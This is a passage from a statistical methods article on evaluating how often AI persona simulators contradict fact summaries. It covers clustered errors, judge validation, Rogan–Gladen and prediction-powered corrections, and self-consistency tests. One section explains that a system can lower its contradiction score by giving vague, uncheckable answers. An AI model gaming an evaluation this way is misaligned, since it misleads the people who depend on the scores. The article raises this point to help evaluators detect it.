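Here R is the set of scored responses, r is one response, ℓ(r) is the judge's label for it, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". The evaluator should exclude from R any response for which the judge returns no valid label, and report how many it excluded.

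The formula pools the responses about everyone into one set. An evaluator can instead calculate a ratio for each person and average those ratios:

CR_avg = (1/P) × Σ (c_p ÷ n_p)

where P is the number of people, n_p is the number of responses about person p, and c_p is the number of those that are contradictions. The two versions differ when some people have more responses than others. If an actor has 15 contradictions in 300 responses (5%) and Dana Reyes has 4 in 20 (20%), the pooled ratio is 19/320, or 5.9%, but the average per person is 12.5%.

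The pooled ratio estimates how often a randomly chosen response is a contradiction, while the average of per-person ratios estimates how often a randomly chosen person's responses are contradictions. InterviewSim (Li et al.) defines the ratio by pooling but reports its main results as averages over people. The average is better for predicting how a system will do with new people, but it is noisy when people have few responses, since one contradiction in five responses gives a person a ratio of 20%.

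### The neutral share

The contradiction ratio can be misleading if the evaluator doesn't also report how many responses were neutral. In this example, two systems answer the same 100 questions.

| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction ratio | Contradictions among checkable responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 6 | 54 | 40 | 6% | 6/60 = 10% |
| System B | 4 | 16 | 80 | 4% | 4/20 = 20% |

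A response is checkable here if its label is entailment or contradiction. System B has the lower contradiction ratio, but when the summary covers what it says, it is wrong twice as often as System A. The two measures are related by

contradiction ratio = (1 − neutral share) × contradictions among checkable responses

which gives 0.60 × 10% = 6% for System A and 0.20 × 20% = 4% for System B. A system can therefore lower its ratio either by making fewer errors or by giving more neutral responses.

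A system can give more neutral responses by being vague. Suppose Dana's first album came out in 2011, but the system has the year as 2012. The label depends on how precisely the response gives the date.

| Response | Label |
|---|---|
| "My first album came out in 2012." | Contradiction |
| "My first album came out in the early 2010s." | Entailment |
| "I've been making records for a good while now." | Neutral |

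InterviewSim's prompt makes vague responses neutral, so only the most specific responses count against the system. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes a judge prompt with a similar rule, "Wrong-but-vague is NOT a hallucination." The rule is reasonable for finding invented details, but a score based on it rewards systems that avoid details.

A system can lower its share of contradictions among checkable responses by being specific only about well-known facts, so switching to this measure doesn't solve the problem. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, has a similar measure, accuracy on the questions a model attempts. It warns that this measure encourages hedging, and it also reports overall accuracy and the share of questions not attempted. For the same reason, an evaluator using a fact summary should publish the shares of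 all three labels.

Responses without checkable claims can dominate a score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that one training method, FAITH, had a precision (the share of claims with support) of 0.101 on one dataset when responses without claims counted as zero. Excluding those responses raised it to 0.781, which implies that only about 13% of the responses contained any claims. In a contradiction ratio, counting such responses as zero instead makes a system look better.

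InterviewSim's tables give the contradiction ratio but not the neutral share, so some of the differences between its systems could come from some systems giving vaguer answers. Still, some evidence suggests that more interview answers do help. In the first version of the paper, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 86.0% with a name alone to 89.3% with 1,000 earlier answers, and a system can't raise that score by being vague.

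### Which questions and which people

The ratio also depends on what the evaluator asks. In InterviewSim, it is roughly 16% to 23% for social identity questions and under 3.5% for questions about motivations and values. But social identity makes up only 3.8% of the question-answer pairs in the full collection, compared with 27.7% for motivations and values and 61.3% for the person's life story and career. If the test questions have the same mix, ratios of 20% for social identity and 3% for motivations and values would each add about 0.8 percentage points to the overall ratio.

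A change in the mix of questions can move the contradiction ratio a lot even if the system stays the same, for example if the system has a ratio of 20% on social identity questions and 3% on all others.

| Social identity questions | Contradiction ratio |
|---|---|
| 10% of the test | 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 3% = 4.7% |
| 40% of the test | 0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 3% = 9.8% |

This 5.1-point difference is much larger than the 1.4-point difference between the best and worst InterviewSim systems under GPT-4o. The mix of question types doesn't matter when all systems answer the same questions, but it makes ratios from different tests hard to compare. An evaluator can publish the ratio for each question type so that others can recalculate the total for any mix. Epidemiologists do something similar when they adjust for age to compare death rates in two countries.

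Contradiction ratios also vary with people's occupations. Li and colleagues found the lowest ratios for people in science and academia and the highest, about twice as large, for those in film, television and music. They suggest that scientists give more structured interviews, while entertainers tell more anecdotes and often discuss a different project each time. Interviewers may also ask the two groups different kinds of questions, which a breakdown by both occupation and question type would show.

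The ratio is also higher for people with fewer interviews, rising from 6.10–7.10% for the 100 people with the longest records to 8.48–9.00% for all 1,000. Li and colleagues attribute this to the other 900 people having fewer earlier answers (an average of 437, compared with 1,375). That can't be the whole explanation, because the system that is given only a name doesn't use those answers, and its ratio still rose from 7.10% to 9.00%. A more likely reason is that the other 900 people are less famous, so GPT-4.1 learned less about them in training.

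The order of the systems changed as well. With the 100 people, a prompt containing 100 earlier answers gave a lower ratio than a Wikipedia profile (6.1% against 6.3%). With all 1,000, the Wikipedia profile gave the lower ratio, by 0.05 points. Both gaps are too small to support a recommendation.

Li and colleagues also checked whether retrieving earlier answers helps only when an interviewer has asked nearly the same question before. They sorted the test questions into four equal groups by how similar they were to questions the person had already been asked. With GPT-4o as the judge, retrieval slightly raised the contradiction ratio in the two least similar groups, but with Claude or Gemini as the judge, it lowered the ratio even in the least similar group. So repeated questions may explain some of the benefit, but how much depends on the judge.

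### Prompting and fine-tuning

A developer can put interview answers in the prompt or use them to fine-tune the model, which is further training that changes its weights. Li and colleagues compared these approaches on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The contradiction ratio was 14.7% for the base model, 13.8% with interview examples in the prompt, and 16.6% and 18.2% after two kinds of fine-tuning.

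Fine-tuning was associated with more contradictions, even though it improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuned models may have learned to answer in the specific, anecdotal way people talk in interviews, and so made more claims that the summary could contradict, including more wrong ones. The share of neutral labels would help test this explanation, because it should fall after fine-tuning if the explanation is right.

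The results are a reason to try prompting before fine-tuning with a similar model. They cover only one small model and two training methods, so they don't show that fine-tuning generally causes contradictions. The paper also gives no significance test for them. The 0.9-point benefit of interview examples is especially uncertain, because a 0.83-point difference in the GPT-4.1 comparison was not significant under GPT-4o.

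### Sampling error

A different set of test questions would have given a somewhat different ratio. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the evaluator could have asked. If the n responses are independent, the standard error of the ratio is

SE = √(CR × (1 − CR) ÷ n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For 12 contradictions in 200 responses, the ratio is 6%, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the interval runs from 2.7% to 9.3%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many responses. The formula fails when there are no contradictions, because it then gives an error of zero. A system with no contradictions in 50 responses could still have a true ratio of nearly 6%.

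Responses about the same person are not independent. A model may be accurate about one actor's life and inaccurate about another's, and a single error in the fact summary can cause several correct responses to be labeled as contradictions. As a result, 300 responses about one person contain less information than one response about each of 300 people.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple formula for the effect. The variance (the square of the standard error) increases by a factor of

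1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the average number of responses per person. ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how much more alike two responses about the same person are than two about different people. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if all responses about a person have the same result.

InterviewSim's main comparison has 30,355 responses per system, or about 304 for each of 100 people. For a ratio of 7.1%, the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.15 points. If the ICC were 0.02, the variance would be about seven times as large, making the sample equivalent to only about 4,300 independent responses, and the standard error would be 0.39 points. Spreading the same number of responses over 1,000 people would reduce the standard error to 0.19 points, so adding people usually helps more than adding questions about the same people.

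The 0.02 is only an illustration, but real tests show effects of this size. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for three published tests, and allowing for groups of related questions made the error 1.1, 1.9 and 3 times as large. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the groups were the 14 subjects of a multiple-choice exam, with about 859 questions each. The typical ICC was only 0.001, but after allowing for the groups, the exam could not reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking, up from four.

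A common alternative to estimating the ICC is the bootstrap, which draws people at random from the test, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original group. The evaluator recalculates the ratio with all the responses about those people, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows why it matters to draw whole groups. In its test of language models on Indian financial regulations, resampling single questions gave significant differences between 36 of 66 pairs of models, while resampling groups of related documents gave 29.

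Some of the error comes from randomness in the system's output, since the same question can get a different response each time. Miller recommends generating several responses to each question and averaging their scores. In an example where the questions vary evenly from very easy to very hard, two responses per question reduce the variance by a third, and six reduce it by five-ninths. The reduction in this example can never exceed two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions. He advises against making the model's output less random just to reduce the error, because this changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

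None of these intervals includes the variation caused by the choice of judge or the wording of its prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included variation from such choices.

### Testing the difference between two systems

When two systems answer the same questions, analysing the difference between their ratios for each person is better than comparing two separate confidence intervals. Some people are hard for every system, and taking the difference removes much of this shared variation. For example, if each system's ratio has a standard error of 0.39 points, the difference has a standard error of 0.55 points when the systems' results are uncorrelated, but 0.25 points when their correlation is 0.8.

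Li and colleagues use a paired permutation test over people. The idea is that if two systems are equally good, it is a matter of chance which one has the lower ratio for a given person. Swapping the two systems' results for that person would then be just as likely an outcome, and a swap reverses the sign of the difference. The test has four steps:

1. Calculate the difference between the two systems' ratios for each person, and average the differences.
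2. Choose at random whether to reverse the sign of each person's difference, and calculate the average again.
3. Repeat the second step many times.
4. Calculate how often the random averages are at least as far from zero as the real one. This share is the p-value.

For example, suppose the differences between System A and System B for five people are −3, −2, −2, −1 and +1 points. The average is −1.4. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the signs, and six of them give an average of at least 1.4 in either direction. The p-value is 6/32, or about 0.19, which is weak evidence that System A is better. Even if all five differences had been negative, the p-value would have been 2/32, or about 0.06. With five people, this test therefore cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however many questions each person has.

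With 100 people there are too many sign assignments to try them all, so Li and colleagues sample 10,000. A full count is possible with fewer groups. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that set up software environments, has 14 groups of related tasks and so 16,384 possible sign assignments. In one comparison of two models, 24 assignments gave a difference as large as the real one, for a p-value of 0.0015. The signs have to change for a whole group or person at once, because reversing them separately for each response would treat the responses as independent and make the p-value too small.

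InterviewSim reports seven comparisons of the contradiction ratio under each of three judges. Even if there were no real differences, about one of these 21 tests would be expected to give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Li and colleagues chose the comparisons in advance, which prevents them from picking out only the striking ones, but borderline results still deserve caution. One example is the hybrid system's advantage over retrieval, which is 0.56 points under Claude, significant only at the weakest of the paper's levels, and 0.11 points under Gemini, which is not significant.

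A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. With 1,000 earlier answers in date order, the ratio under GPT-4o is 0.55 points lower than with 100 retrieved answers, or about one fewer contradiction per 180 responses. The retrieved answers give a better match to what the person said, so a developer might reasonably accept the extra contradiction.

### Measuring what responses leave out

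A system that leaves out most of the important facts can still have a low contradiction ratio. Recall, the share of the relevant facts that a response includes, measures this problem. Jafari and colleagues calculate it in two ways:

recall = facts covered ÷ all reference facts

weighted recall = importance of the facts covered ÷ importance of all reference facts

A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for how central it is to the topic. The fact's importance is the sum of the two ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

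Suppose an interviewer asks Dana how her career started, and her real answer contains four facts. The 2011 album has an importance of 2, her training as a nurse has 1, and two details about the recording have 0.5 each. A response that mentions only the album has a recall of 1/4, or 25%, but a weighted recall of 2/4, or 50%. The reference here should be the real answer, because scoring against the full fact summary would penalise the response for not mentioning Dana's diet, which nobody asked about.

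Jafari and colleagues tested six models, most of them small. On biographies, recall ranged from 3.0% to 10.9%, and the models covered the most important facts better than the whole list. Unsupported claims were more common than contradicted ones for every model and every type of text, so a contradiction ratio would miss most of the unsupported claims. But the absolute figures are probably too pessimistic. Only 13.3% of GPT-4o mini's claims had support, while Min and colleagues found support for 58.3% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies of the same 183 people. The gap seems more likely to come from incomplete evidence or a stricter judge than from a worse model.

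High precision doesn't guarantee high recall. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) scored texts against complete lists of the facts they should cover. In one test, 82% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims were correct, but they covered only 47% of the listed facts. In a second test, with weather forecasts, the model with the most accurate claims again did not have the best coverage. Asking for longer texts helped only two of five models.

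Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three ways of finding missing facts:

- splitting the response and the sources into short statements and checking which ones entail which;
- generating questions and comparing the answers from the response with those from the sources;
- showing a language model everything at once and asking it to list the covered and missing facts.

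The entailment method was the least accurate, probably because it compared statements without their context. It also takes a lot of computation, needing 2,360 comparisons for a response with 10 statements and a source with 40. The single prompt did best on average, matching the known answers up to 85% of the time. The question method reached 81% and depended less on the choice of model. With a short fact summary, the single prompt is the obvious method to try first.

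The methods give different absolute scores, so an evaluator should use the same one for every system. In a separate test by Dejl and colleagues, the most complete model scored 0.71 with the question method and 0.83 with the single prompt.

### Contradictions between a system's own answers

A system can also contradict itself on subjects that the fact summary doesn't cover. If Dana's summary has nothing about siblings, the judge will label both "I'm an only child" and "my brother taught me guitar" neutral. Someone would have to compare the two responses to see the contradiction.

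*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by interrogating a simulated person. The test begins with 10 questions about basic facts such as year of birth, occupation and children. A language model then asks 40 follow-up questions, each based on the earlier answers, and finally repeats the first 10. A judge compares every answer with everything that came before it, which can reveal conflicts that no single pair of answers would show. In one case, a simulated person named their spouse, then said someone of that name had died in 2004, and later dated their marriage certificate to 2018.

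The researchers calculate two scores. Cooperativeness is the share of questions that get a substantive answer. The non-contradiction rate is the share of answers, after the first substantive one, that do not conflict with earlier answers. They combine the two as a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low:

internal consistency = 2 × cooperativeness × non-contradiction ÷ (cooperativeness + non-contradiction)

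The study tested 63 real people and eight groups of 10 simulated people. The table shows the real people and five of the simulated groups.

| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
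| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Consistent LLM does slightly better than real people on contradictions alone, but it gave a substantive answer to only one question in five, and many of its other answers were irrelevant. System B in the earlier example is similar, with 96% of its responses free of contradictions and 20% checkable. The comparison is not exact, because a neutral response can be a full answer on a subject that the summary doesn't cover.

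The real people also contradicted themselves in about 6% of their answers, according to the judge, so a system that never contradicts itself is more consistent than the people it is supposed to imitate.

Consistent LLM and OpenCharacter, the two fine-tuned groups in the study, had the lowest internal consistency. This resembles InterviewSim's result for Qwen3-8B, but it is weaker evidence against fine-tuning. InterviewSim used the same model throughout its comparison, while five of the other groups here ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so the difference could come from the underlying model.

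Repeating questions also shows whether a system contradicts its own earlier answers. Some systems changed basic facts within a single conversation, and one changed a year of birth from 1999 to 1944. Kim and colleagues also repeated the basic questions in a new conversation, where the system could not see its earlier answers. DeepPersona, one of the prompted groups, gave consistent answers 92% of the time, while Consistent LLM did so only 31% of the time. An evaluator can add this check to an interview test with little extra work by asking a few of the factual questions twice.

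These checks need no fact summary, so they also work for private individuals with little published about them. But a system that always gives Dana's birthplace as York would pass them all. *PICON* compares some claims with web pages, such as whether a university offers a particular course, but not claims about the person's own life. Only a comparison with the fact summary would show that Dana was born in Leeds.

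## Checking the judge against people and correcting the ratio

A judge's false alarms raise the contradiction ratio, and missed contradictions lower it. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the judge makes either error, so people have to label some of the same responses. An evaluator can then estimate the ratio people would have found if they had labelled every response.

### InterviewSim's human check

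The 300 labels that two annotators checked for Li and colleagues also give an estimate of the judge's accuracy. The annotators first practised on 20 items and discussed where they disagreed. They then checked each label and corrected any that were wrong, and a third person settled their disagreements. The judge matched the final labels 88.3% of the time on whether a response was a contradiction.

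That figure is probably too high, because the annotators saw the judge's label and explanation first, which can make them overlook both false alarms and misses. Li and colleagues could have hidden the label and explanation, as they hid the judge's scores when the same annotators checked its content similarity ratings.

Li and colleagues don't say which judge the annotators checked. They added the human check in the paper's revision, which has three judges. The judges' ratios differ too much for all three to have the same error rates, so a result for one is not evidence about the others.

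### Cohen's kappa and the missing counts

Accuracy is a poor measure when contradictions are rare. If 7% of responses are contradictions, a judge that never flags anything is 93% accurate. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the judge and the annotators use each label. If they each call a third of the responses contradictions, they will agree by chance on 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 56% of them. An observed agreement of 88.3% then gives a kappa of 0.74.

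InterviewSim's published kappa for the judge is 0.734, almost exactly this value. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.845 with each other, so the judge agreed with people somewhat less than they agreed among themselves. The match with 0.74 suggests that about a third of the 300 sampled responses were contradictions (two thirds would also fit, but is less plausible). If only 7% had been contradictions, the same accuracy would have given a kappa of about 0.10. A third is far more than the 6% to 20% that the three judges found in the full data. Li and colleagues don't explain how they drew the sample, but they probably picked extra responses that the judge had flagged, since the judge's labels were the only ones available at that stage.

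Picking extra contradictions is sensible, because a random sample of 300 might contain only 20. But the accuracy and kappa measured on the resulting sample don't apply to the full data. Suppose a judge catches 85% of contradictions and clears 95% of other responses. Its kappa is 0.81 when a third of the responses are contradictions, but the same judge's kappa is 0.44 when only 2.6% are.

More importantly, Li and colleagues don't publish a confusion matrix, which counts the right and wrong labels of each kind. An accuracy of 88.3% means 35 errors, which could be false alarms, misses or a mixture. The table shows three possible matrices that all give this accuracy and a kappa of 0.734. The last column uses each one to correct GPT-4o's ratio of 7.1% for the name-only system, assuming the flagged and unflagged responses were each sampled at random.

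| Errors | Flagged, correct | Flagged, false alarm | Not flagged, missed | Not flagged, correct | 7.1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only false alarms | 77 | 35 | 0 | 188 | 4.9% |
| Both kinds | 80 | 20 | 15 | 185 | 12.6% |
| Only misses | 77 | 0 | 35 | 188 | 21.7% |

In the middle row, people confirmed 80 of the 100 flagged responses and found 15 contradictions among the 200 others. The corrected ratio is therefore 7.1% × 80/100 + 92.9% × 15/200 = 12.6%. The judge leaves 93% of all responses unflagged, so missing contradictions in even a small share of them has a large effect on the ratio. The published figures are compatible with a true ratio from about 5% to 22%, and four counts like those above would have been enough to determine it.

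The same caution applies to agreement figures for biographies. When Cowen-Breen and colleagues scored Gemini 2.5 Pro's biographies of computer scientists, they took the majority of five verdicts from that same model as the truth. They justify this by citing Du and colleagues, who found that such a method agreed with human annotators more than 95% of the time. But if 5% of the facts were inconsistent with the biographies, a judge that marked every fact as consistent would also be right 95% of the time. The figure also comes from older models, so Gemini's agreement with people could be higher or lower.

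### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Sensitivity is the share of true contradictions that the judge labels contradiction, and specificity is the share of other responses that it leaves unflagged. An evaluator can use both to estimate the true contradiction ratio from the measured one, with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to language model judges.

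Let θ be the true share of responses with a contradiction and p the share that the judge flags. The flagged responses are the contradictions that it catches plus its false alarms:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a measured ratio of 7.1%, a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, this is

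θ = (0.071 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.021 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 2.6%

Among 1,000 responses, 26 would be real contradictions. The judge would catch 22 of them and wrongly flag 49 of the other 974 responses. About two thirds of its 71 flags would be false alarms, even though it would label about 95% of the responses correctly.

With a specificity of 0.90, the same calculation gives −3.9%, which is impossible. A judge with that specificity should flag about 10% of responses even if the system never contradicts the summary, but this judge flagged only 7.1%. Apart from sampling error, the specificity of any judge better than guessing must be at least 1 minus the measured ratio, which is 0.929 here. A negative result usually means that the estimate of specificity came from too few responses, or from responses that were harder to label than the ones in the test.

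The raw ratio is not always too high. Lee and colleagues show that it overstates the truth below a certain level and understates it above. For a judge with these error rates, the level is

(1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity) = 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 25%

With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the judge's false alarms outnumber its misses when the contradiction ratio is below 25%. Most ratios are low enough that specificity matters much more than sensitivity. Lowering sensitivity to 0.75 raises a corrected ratio of 2.6% to 3.0%, while lowering specificity to 0.94 instead reduces it to 1.4%.

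An easy mistake is to calculate sensitivity and specificity directly from a sample with extra flagged responses. In the middle row of the table above, the judge caught 80 of 95 contradictions, an apparent sensitivity of 84%, and its apparent specificity was 90%. The formula then gives −3.6% instead of 12.6%. The extra flagged responses give the sample too many of the contradictions that the judge caught and too few of those that it missed. Out of 1,000 responses in the full data, the judge would flag 71, correctly in 57 cases, and miss about 70 contradictions among the other 929. The true sensitivity is 57 out of 127, or 45%.

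### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method skips sensitivity and specificity. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the responses, and the evaluator measures how far the judge's ratio is from theirs in that sample. Subtracting the difference from the ratio for all responses gives the corrected ratio:

corrected ratio = judge's ratio, all responses − (judge's ratio, sample − people's ratio, sample)

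Suppose the judge flags 7.1% of 30,000 responses. In a random sample of 500, it flags 36 (7.2%), and people find 21 contradictions (4.2%). The judge's ratio is 3 points too high in the sample, so we subtract 3 points from 7.1% to get a corrected ratio of 4.1%. The judge catches only 11 of the 21 contradictions and raises 25 false alarms, but the subtraction corrects for the net effect of both errors.

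A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

corrected ratio = people's ratio, sample + λ × (judge's ratio, all responses − judge's ratio, sample)

When λ is 1, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels in the sample. The evaluator picks the λ that gives the smallest standard error. In this example, that λ is about 0.28. The table compares the methods on these 500 labels.

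| Method | Estimated ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels only | 4.2% | 0.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.1% | 1.2 points |
| PPI++ | 4.2% | 0.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.0% | 2.3 points |

The four estimates are close together, but their precision is very different. Ordinary prediction-powered inference is less precise here than using people's labels alone, because this judge makes more mistakes than there are contradictions. PPI++ is slightly more precise than people's labels alone, and the gain would be much larger with a better judge.

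Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that part of this ranking holds generally. With large random samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and a well-tuned PPI++ is at least as good as either. They also show that for yes/no labels, PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to a simple calculation. The evaluator finds the share of real contradictions among the flagged responses and among the unflagged ones, then weights the two shares by how common flagged and unflagged responses are in the full data. The last column of the table of InterviewSim's possible errors uses this calculation.

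Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' replies. They used three pairs of models with between 414 and 494 human choices each, treated a random 10% as the labelled sample, and estimated how often people preferred the first model. Across 1,000 random splits, the 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The test was hard because each pair had fewer than 50 human labels and the judges were not much better than guessing. But the uncorrected ratio was worse in another way, because for some pairs its interval was narrow and never contained the true value.

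Rogan–Gladen is still the better choice when the labelled sample has a different share of contradictions from the test. Suppose an evaluator has 100 responses with contradictions and 100 without, perhaps from an earlier project. People's ratio in that sample is 50% by design, so the subtraction in prediction-powered inference doesn't work. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen here because sensitivity and specificity can still be valid. This requires the judge's chance of a mistake to depend only on whether a response contains a contradiction. If the old contradictions all involved wrong dates and the new ones are mostly reversed opinions, the correction will be wrong.

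Prediction-powered inference can also correct a cheap judge's score towards an expensive judge's. In the biography test by Cowen-Breen and colleagues, the cheap judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, with up to three copies debating each fact for up to two rounds. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on 250 items to correct the cheap verdicts. The best version of the cheap judge depended on the budget, and a method that divided the budget among several versions had the lowest error throughout. The corrected score estimates the score Gemini 2.5 Pro would have given, including its mistakes, which only human labels can remove. More reasoning may not remove them. In a separate experiment on mathematical proofs, the same researchers found that longer reasoning made the judge more accurate but did not generally reduce its systematic bias.

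The method also works if the judge gives a probability of contradiction instead of a label. The gain then depends on how well the probabilities separate contradictions from other responses, and probabilities can be right on average without doing this well. In *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), language models rated true and false statements by comparing how likely each statement was under a factual and a non-factual prompt. The probabilities had a smaller calibration error in Thai than in English (0.06 against 0.16), but they ranked a true statement above a false one only 60% of the time in Thai, compared with 78% in English. Probabilities like the Thai ones would add little to the human labels.

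### Confidence intervals

A corrected ratio is uncertain for two reasons. The test contains a limited number of responses, and people labelled even fewer. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and n is the number of responses in the test. In the labelled sample, people found a contradiction in m₁ responses and no contradiction in m₀.

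Suppose the estimates of 0.85 and 0.95 come from 100 contradictions and 200 other responses, and the test covers InterviewSim's 30,355 responses. The corrected ratio is 2.6%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval is 0% to 5.8%. The simple formula for the uncorrected ratio gives a standard error of only 0.15 points. Almost 99% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about specificity, so scoring more responses with the judge would barely reduce the error. The evaluator needs more human labels, mainly for responses without a contradiction.

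Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about 10 responses with a contradiction and 10 without, then using the rough error rates to decide how to split the remaining labelling between the two types. In this example, their variance formula gives a ratio of about 23 responses without a contradiction to each response with one. The evaluator can't follow this ratio exactly, because a response's type isn't known until someone has labelled it.

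The formula treats all responses as independent. When many responses concern the same person, a bootstrap over people is safer. This bootstrap works with any of the corrections, as long as it resamples both the human-labelled responses and the test set.

### Errors that differ between systems

Using one set of human labels for every system saves work, but it is safe only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for all of them. Small differences can change the ranking. Suppose the measured ratios are 7.1% for a system that works from a name alone and 5.7% for one with 1,000 earlier interview answers. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 for both, the corrected ratios are 2.6% and 0.9%. If specificity is actually 0.97 for the second system, its corrected ratio is 3.3%, which makes it worse than the first.

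Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions with known answers, and a judge decided whether each answer was correct. Fiedler measured the judge's quality for each model as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, a judge based on Mistral Large scored 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The table shows estimates of how much more accurate Gemma was than Qwen.

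| Method | Gemma's lead, biology | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

No correction gives a trustworthy comparison when the judge is this poor. The correction with shared labels made the error much worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels was the only method in the table that gave the right sign, but its interval also missed the true value.

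The mathematics questions were a milder case. The true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the judge's quality did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points. A non-significant difference in the judge's quality is therefore not enough to justify sharing labels, especially when two systems are close.

InterviewSim's results suggest that at least one judge's error rates differ between systems. GPT-4o gives the short Wikipedia profile and the 100 retrieved answers the same ratio, 6.27%, but Claude gives them 20.1% and 14.9%, and Gemini gives them 16.2% and 12.6%. If each judge had the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems, equal ratios under GPT-4o would mean that the true ratios were about equal, and Claude's and Gemini's ratios would be too. Either some judge's error rates change from one system to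 the other, or GPT-4o is so weak at detecting contradictions that a real difference barely changes its ratio. In both cases, a single correction for all eight systems would be unsafe.

### Tests with corrupted answers

An evaluator can also create contradictions on purpose and count how many the judge finds. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A language model paraphrases a correct answer, and a parser picks out its names, numbers and other factual parts. The method excludes anything already in the question, ranks the remaining parts by importance and divides them into four groups. The model then alters one group after another, producing four versions with more and more errors. In an answer about American independence, the first version moves the declaration to 5 August 1776, and the last has the colonies break away from Spain.

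Two people compared 100 of the altered answers with expert-written versions at the same level of error, without knowing which was which, and rated 85% of the pairs as ties. When the researchers tested scoring methods on the altered answers, those that split an answer into claims tracked the growing number of errors better than a judge that rated the whole answer. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, language models acting as judges in an earlier benchmark, FBI (2024), missed the damage in more than half of its altered answers on average, though they did better when given a reference answer. Current models should detect more of these changes.

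The held-out answers are a convenient starting point for checking a contradiction ratio. If Dana Reyes told an interviewer that her first album came out in 2011, the evaluator can change the year to 2012 and see whether the judge labels the answer a contradiction. The fact summary must include the original year, because otherwise the correct label is neutral. The evaluator can also run the judge on the unaltered answers, which should almost never contradict the summary because it comes from them. If the judge flags 4% of them, its specificity on this kind of text is about 96%, or slightly higher if some of the flags come from errors in the summary. This test needs no human labels, and it measures the false positive rate, the error rate that matters most when contradictions are rare.

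Such a test probably overestimates the judge's sensitivity. A changed year conflicts directly with one statement in the summary, while real contradictions are often vaguer or depend on two statements together. Gharsallah and colleagues note that people wrote every error in an earlier benchmark, BUMP, because errors from models were systematically different. Corrupted answers are therefore most useful for comparing judges and prompts, and for catching a judge that misses even obvious errors. The final correction should come from people's labels on the system's real responses.

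### Drawing and labelling a validation sample

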